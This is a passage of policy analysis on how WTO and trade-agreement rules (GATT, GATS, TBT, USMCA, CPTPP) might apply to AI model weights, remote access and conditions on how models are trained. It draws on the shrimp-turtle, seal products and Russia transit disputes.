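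Remote access looks like a service, since the weights never move. A country's commitments on services may be less clear, since many date from the 1990s. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* points out that the negotiators had pre-Google business models in mind, and asks whether those commitments are still tenable. But the WTO's judges held in a 2009 dispute that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet. By the same reasoning, a country that opened its market for data processing may also have opened it to chatbots.

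Weights sent to a buyer abroad are the hardest case to classify. The buyer gets a lasting copy that it can store, run and modify, much as it could with a machine. If the seller mailed the same file on a hard drive, customs would treat the drive as a good. But a download has no physical form and does not pass through customs, and the developer usually licenses the file instead of selling it. Putting the drive and the download under different agreements would be odd, but governments have accepted that split for ordinary software for decades.

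Published weights don't fit well as either goods or services, because they have no buyer and no price. A government that blocked the download page might be restricting a hosting service, however the file itself is classified.

Few writers conclude that AI falls outside trade law. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) rejects that view, though it also argues that governments should regulate foreign AI and make it "locally responsible". *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that the dispute over whether AI products are goods or services does not exempt them from existing rules. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Soprana finds that an AI policy comes under the GATS if it affects trade in services, but that how strictly the GATS limits the policy depends partly on how the services are classified. A single rule can also come under both the goods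 and the services agreements, for example if it covers both model weights and remote access.

The leading rulings concern goods, but they also matter for services because the general exceptions in the GATS open with almost the same words as those in the GATT.

### Shrimp, turtles and process requirements

A process requirement is a trade condition on how a product was made, rather than on anything an inspector can measure in the product. A condition on how an AI model was trained is one example. Another was Section 609, an American law that banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that might harm sea turtles. Trawlers can spare the turtles by fitting their nets with an escape hatch called a turtle excluder device, but nobody can tell from a frozen shrimp whether the net had one. The United States therefore certified countries and barred shrimp caught by commercial trawlers in the waters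 of uncertified countries.

India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the ban. According to *US–Shrimp*, a commentary on the case, the United States did not dispute that the ban broke the GATT's rule against import restrictions. The US defence relied on Article XX, the list of general exceptions. To use an exception, a country must first show that its measure serves a listed purpose. The measure must then satisfy the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, which forbids disguised trade restrictions and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail".

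In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body reversed a lower panel's finding that conditions on other countries' policies could not qualify for an exception under Article XX. It reasoned that many measures under Article XX make market access depend on exporting countries' policies, so excluding them all would leave most of the exceptions useless. It also found that protecting turtles came under the exception for exhaustible natural resources. The ruling is the main reason to think that WTO law does not forbid training conditions outright.

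The Appellate Body did not decide whether a country may protect something that lies wholly abroad. It found enough of a connection to the United States because the turtles migrate through American waters. A safety rule would have a clear connection to the importing country, because people there would use the model, while a rule about the pay of overseas workers who labelled the training data would have a weaker one.

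The United States still lost, because of how it applied the law. It kept the law but rewrote the guidelines. Malaysia challenged the new guidelines, and the Appellate Body upheld them in *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001).

| Fault found in 1998 | Revised approach | Equivalent for a training condition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States | Any programme "comparable in effectiveness" could qualify | Accept different kinds of proof if they are equally reliable |
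| Shrimp caught with the device stayed out if the country was uncertified | The guidelines allowed such shrimp in | Let a careful developer qualify even if its home country has no approval |
| The United States negotiated seriously with some countries only | It made comparable efforts with countries around the Indian Ocean | Offer talks to every country whose developers the rule affects |
| Applicants got no hearing, written reasons or appeal | Officials had to explain a preliminary refusal and consider new information | Tell a developer why its proof failed and let it reply |

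The deadlines had also been unequal. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to adapt, and the rest had four months. The United States argued that the devices had improved in the meantime, but the Appellate Body was not persuaded because governments still needed time to pass rules and enforce them on hundreds or thousands of boats. The fourteen countries had also received more help with the technology.

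Malaysia argued in the second case that the United States had to conclude an international agreement, not merely negotiate one. The Appellate Body replied that this requirement would give every negotiating partner a veto. It upheld the ban, but only as long as the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement.

The second row of the table poses a problem for the proposal to admit AI only from certified countries. As Trager and colleagues describe it, a developer with perfect records would be excluded if its government had no certificate. The Appellate Body found a similar exclusion hard to reconcile with the stated aim of saving turtles. Trager and colleagues also propose that the organisation monitor companies directly where a government cannot afford a regulator. This would help if the organisation did the same for developers in any uncertified country.

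### What the seal case changed

In 2009 the EU banned most seal products, mainly because the public objected to how hunters killed the seals. The exceptions included one for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO. The WTO's summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), records that the Appellate Body accepted the ban as "necessary to protect public morals". A moral objection to how a product is made can therefore justify keeping it out. A government could plausibly make that argument about a model trained on images of child abuse, even if the model would never produce such images.

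The EU still lost because of the Inuit exception, which gave seal products from Greenland access that most Canadian and Norwegian products could not get. The EU failed to show that this exception met the chapeau's requirements. A country that exempted its own small developers or its national-language model from a training rule would run a similar risk.

According to ASIL's *Sealing the Deal*, the ruling also set out important new doctrine on discrimination by rules that look neutral. Under the ruling, a country complaining under the GATT's equal-treatment articles needs to show only that the rule gives its products worse opportunities than competing products get. The importing country's reasons for the rule count only at the next stage, under Article XX, where it has to prove them.

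The part of the seal case on the TBT Agreement may matter most for AI. The agreement covers mandatory rules that set "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". *WTO Seal Products Case* explains that the agreement is generally harder to comply with than the GATT, because it directly requires rules to be necessary and has no list of general exceptions. In its report, the Appellate Body saw no basis for treating the hunter's identity or the purpose of the hunt as a product characteristic. It did not decide whether the seal rules concerned a "related" production method, so it remains unclear what "related" covers.

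By the same reasoning, the ownership of a book is not a characteristic of a model trained on it. But training data shapes a model much more than a hunter's identity shapes a sealskin. A model trained on medical journals gives different answers from one trained on novels. There is therefore a fairly strong argument that data rules concern a related production method, and a similar argument applies to a compute ceiling.

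If the TBT Agreement does apply, it covers how a country checks compliance with a rule as well as the rule itself. Article 5.1.2 in effect requires checks to be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that a product complies. Canada and Norway brought claims under this article, but the Appellate Body's ruling left the panel's findings on those claims without legal effect.

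The seal case also shows that border officials can enforce rules that depend on facts they cannot see. The Appellate Body noted that it was difficult to verify whether a product contained seal at all. The EU required each lawful product to carry a numbered document from a recognised body, and later invoices had to repeat the number. Customs officers could therefore check the document without any knowledge of seals.

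### A training-data rule, step by step

Suppose Brazil lets companies sell model weights only if an approved auditor has confirmed, from a record the auditor can replay, that the developer trained on no pirated books. The rule covers both Brazilian and foreign developers. The United States complains, and a panel decides that weights are goods.

**Like products.** The equal-treatment rules apply to products that are alike. To judge likeness, panels usually look at physical properties, uses, consumers' preferences and customs classification. A panel would probably find two chatbots of similar ability alike even if one was trained on pirated books, because they do the same work for the same customers. Their weights would differ, but so would the weights from two lawful training runs. Brazil could argue that its consumers care about authors, but it would need evidence that they choose chatbots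 on that basis.

The rule doesn't mention nationality, but it could still discriminate in favour of Brazil's developers. They might have started keeping replayable records when their government told them to, by which time American developers had already finished training. Under the seal ruling, the panel would ask how the rule affected American models' opportunities to compete, and Brazil would probably have to defend it under Article XX.

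Brazil would need an exception that fits the purpose of its rule. The exception that covered turtles is for natural resources, so it cannot help. Another exception covers measures necessary to secure compliance with a country's lawful regulations, and it mentions copyright. But Brazil would have the same problem as the EU. Brazilian copyright law probably did not govern copying done in California, so it is unclear which Brazilian law the border rule would enforce. Brazil might argue that the weights contain copies of the books, or it might rely on the exception for public morals.

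The exceptions for copyright and public morals require that a measure be necessary. This is a stricter test than the one for the United States' turtle law, which only had to relate to conservation. Panels weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. Replay would contribute little to protecting copyright, because random checks would probably miss a small collection of pirated books. The rule would exclude honest developers who had kept no records and admit most of those who cheated carefully. Brazil would have a better case for a ceiling on compute, because random replay is good at exposing a large hidden training run.

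The United States would suggest less restrictive alternatives, such as a signed declaration backed by fines, a published list of sources, or an audit when somebody produces evidence of piracy. The EU's rules already work roughly this way. Brazil could answer that a declaration does not catch liars, and that WTO members may choose how much protection they want. That answer is convincing only if the proof Brazil requires would catch more liars than a declaration would. For a rule about safety, the obvious alternative is to test the finished model.

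Hardly any developer could supply the proof Brazil wants, but that alone does not make the requirement arbitrary under the chapeau. If no developer could supply it, including Brazilian ones, the rule would treat all countries equally, and the main objection would be that it is unnecessary. If a few could, the outcome would depend on why the others could not. A developer would have a weak complaint if it had ignored two years' notice to keep records, but a good one if its competitors qualified only because Brazil's auditors owned the right chips.

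The time allowed for compliance is probably the most important detail. Shrimp exporters could fit new nets within months, but a developer that kept no records of a training run can't create them after the model is finished. A rule that applied immediately to existing models would therefore look worse than the four-month deadline the Appellate Body criticised. Brazil could reduce the risk by covering only training runs that began after it had published the technical requirements. It could also accept hardware attestation or a foreign regulator's audit instead of replay if they gave similar assurance, and offer every country the same technical help.

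### When proof is missing: the carbon border comparison

The EU already charges importers based on verified facts about how their goods were made. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers and a few other goods. For goods imported since January 2026, importers must buy certificates for the greenhouse gases released in making them, with a deduction for any carbon price paid abroad.

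A steel producer that wants the EU to use its actual emissions has an accredited verifier confirm them. Steel without verified figures can still enter, but the importer uses a default value, generally based on average emissions for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. A producer with low emissions therefore has a reason to pay for verification, while one with high emissions may prefer the default.

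An AI authority could set default values for training compute. If a model's weights are published, the authority could count the active parameters itself and would need to assume only the number of training tokens. The declared figures above show how much the default value would depend on that assumption.

| Model | Declared tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 |
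| Solar Open 2 | About 800 |
| Solar Open | About 1,640 |

Take DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, and suppose the authority does not accept the company's token count. If it assumes the highest ratio in the table, the model had about 61 trillion training tokens, and the 6ND formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (6.1 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although DeepSeek's own figures give only 3.3 × 10^24. If the authority instead averages the four ratios and adds 30%, the estimate is about 7.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. DeepSeek would have a reason to prove its real figure under the first default but not under the second. Developers provide more evidence under a harsh default, but small ones that cannot afford an audit face heavier duties.

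Defaults suit quantities, but they do not work well for claims such as "no pirated books", because presuming the worst about a developer that lacks proof amounts to a ban. A government could soften this by requiring developers that cannot document their sources to pay instead, for instance into a fund for authors.

Verifying emissions is also easier than verifying training. A steel plant is still running when the verifier visits, and its fuel bills and meters provide most of the information needed. Missing a small source of emissions barely changes the total, whereas a small hidden dataset may be exactly what the rule is meant to detect.

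Russia challenged the legality of the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism at the WTO in May 2025. The option to submit actual emissions figures should help the EU, because it lets a low-emission producer in a high-emission country avoid being assessed at the national average, much as the revised American guidelines let in turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries.

### Accepting another country's checks

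A government can keep its own rule on AI training and still let foreign laboratories check compliance. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts the other's test results or certificates for specified products. The EU and the United States have had one since 1998 that covers telecommunications equipment and other products. An American laboratory can test a device against European requirements, so the manufacturer doesn't have to send it to Europe for a second test.

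Under the same arrangement for compute, an auditor in California could apply the European Commission's counting rules, including its treatment of synthetic data, and send the Commission a certificate. The training records would stay in California. This would require less of the EU than certifying whole governments, because the EU would still set the rules and would trust the auditor only to apply them correctly.

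Article 6 of the TBT Agreement requires members to accept foreign checks whenever possible, even when the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the results are equally reliable. It also encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements. For services, the GATS requires a country that recognises one partner's certificates to give others an adequate opportunity to negotiate the same terms. Allies that accepted only each other's auditors could therefore face a complaint.

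In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) make a related case for "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. They expect it to help trade, make it easier for new companies to enter a market and stop multinationals from seeking out the mildest regulator. Their plan for standards bodies is to develop technical standards first and then use certification to connect national systems. That order makes sense for training, because two auditors cannot recognise each other's compute figures if one counts all ten models that were merged and the other counts only the largest.

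### Source-code clauses

Some newer trade agreements limit the evidence a government can demand. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person of another member country. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a similar ban that does not mention algorithms.

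Whether these clauses block a training condition depends on what the inspector asks for:

- **Training code** is source code in the ordinary sense. An authority that demanded it before admitting a model would probably breach either clause, unless an exception applied.
- **Weights** are less likely to count. Nobody writes them, and nobody can read them as a program. A developer could reply that they do the work that written instructions do in other software, but neither clause mentions learned numbers.
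- **Training data** is not source code, and neither is a list of sources or a bill for chip-hours.

Replaying a training run requires the code as well as the data, so it is the method these clauses are most likely to restrict. Hashes of training records are safer because they reveal nothing about the code. A zero-knowledge proof may fall in between, since it usually reveals the training procedure, which a developer could call an algorithm.

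Under the USMCA, a regulator or court can still require source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. Canada could therefore demand an American developer's training code if it suspected the developer of making a false declaration. If Canada demanded code from every developer before allowing their models in, that would be harder to describe as specific.

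The CPTPP has no such exception for regulators, but its clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A chatbot sold to millions would probably count as mass-market, while a model adapted for one power company would not. A government could also rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which are drawn from the GATS.

These clauses protect only companies from member countries. China belongs to neither agreement, so a Chinese developer cannot use them. An American developer can invoke the USMCA against Canada and Mexico, but it has no rights under the CPTPP, which the United States never joined. A separate 2019 agreement gives American developers similar protection in Japan.

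Recent American trade deals restrict governments more than WTO law does. The agreement the United States signed with Malaysia in October 2025 would stop Malaysia from making American companies hand over technology, production processes, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. "Production process" is a fair description of a training run, and "proprietary knowledge" could cover the weights, the list of data sources and the training records. A country bound by a clause this broad might be unable to ask an American developer for anything beyond a declaration, even though WTO law would allow it to ask for more.

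### The e-commerce agreement and duties on downloads

The WTO's newest digital rules would add little to this. In July 2024, a large group of members settled the text of an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which has no source-code clause. The United States had withdrawn its support for strong rules on source code the year before. The agreement can become part of the WTO's rules only if every member consents, and India was among those that objected.

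From 1998, members repeatedly renewed a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports that it expired for the first time on 30 March 2026, after a conference of trade ministers in Cameroon failed to extend it.

Accounts of the failure differ. According to the *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) from USTR, the American government's trade office, Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. The United States Studies Centre's *By the numbers* describes a disagreement in which Washington wanted a permanent moratorium and Brazil proposed four years. They may describe different stages of the talks, because the 2030 date looks like an American compromise.

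The moratorium covered only customs duties on electronic transmissions, so it never limited conditions on how a model was trained. Its expiry matters here mainly because a government could now charge a duty on downloaded weights if the developer supplied no proof of how the model was trained. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) expresses doubt that countries will start charging duties on electronic transmissions at once, given the practical difficulties. For open models, one difficulty is that a percentage duty on a free download is zero. Many countries also remain bound by separate agreements that ban these duties, including the USMCA and the CPTPP.

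### Export conditions and national security

Article XI of the GATT forbids restrictions on exports as well as imports, apart from duties and other charges. If weights are goods, an export licence that officials may refuse is very likely a restriction. If BIS had enforced its control on model weights, a Polish company that was denied a model might have asked its government or the EU to complain. The GATS, which covers trade in services, has no comparable general ban on export restrictions. A government that cut off foreigners' remote access to a model would therefore run less risk of breaching WTO law than one that blocked the transfer of its weights.

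The exporting country would probably rely on Article XXI, the security exception. Among other things, it lets a country take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". It also covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies.

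In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and a WTO panel ruled for Russia on the facts. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. In an emergency, a country has wide freedom to define its security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to those interests.

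Under that test, the United States could make a reasonable case for refusing weights to a Chinese company with military customers. Refusing them to a Polish hospital would be harder to justify, though the United States might argue that the hospital could pass the model on to someone else. A ban on importing Kimi K3 for fear of sabotage might qualify if a panel accepted that relations with China amounted to an emergency. A ban imposed because authors weren't paid for the use of their work probably would not qualify, however bad relations were.

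Bot Populi's *What Does Trade Have to Do with AI Regulation?* criticises a digital trade agreement for copying these exceptions, which it considers far too narrow for military uses of AI in peacetime. It describes them as covering nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime policy, but omits the "other emergency", the part that mattered in the Russian case and that governments would most often need for AI.

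### What a ruling is worth

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its members. Panels still rule, but a government that loses can appeal anyway, and the panel's report then has no legal force. The United States filed such appeals after panels in 2022 rejected its argument that security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs.

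The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A Chinese complaint about a European training rule could therefore end in a binding decision, while an American complaint could do so only if the EU chose not to appeal.

The old rulings still have some influence. Government lawyers use them when drafting laws, and most countries would rather defend a measure as lawful than admit it is unlawful. Other trade agreements have their own panels. In December 2024, a USMCA panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn, and Mexico withdrew them within two months. A source-code clause in such an agreement may therefore restrain a government more than the GATT does.

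Even a working court would take years to rule. The seal case took more than three years from the creation of the first panel to the final ruling. In the shrimp case, more than five years passed between the worldwide ban and the decision that upheld it. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months, so if a complaint about K3 took as long as the seal case, roughly six newer models would come out before it ended.
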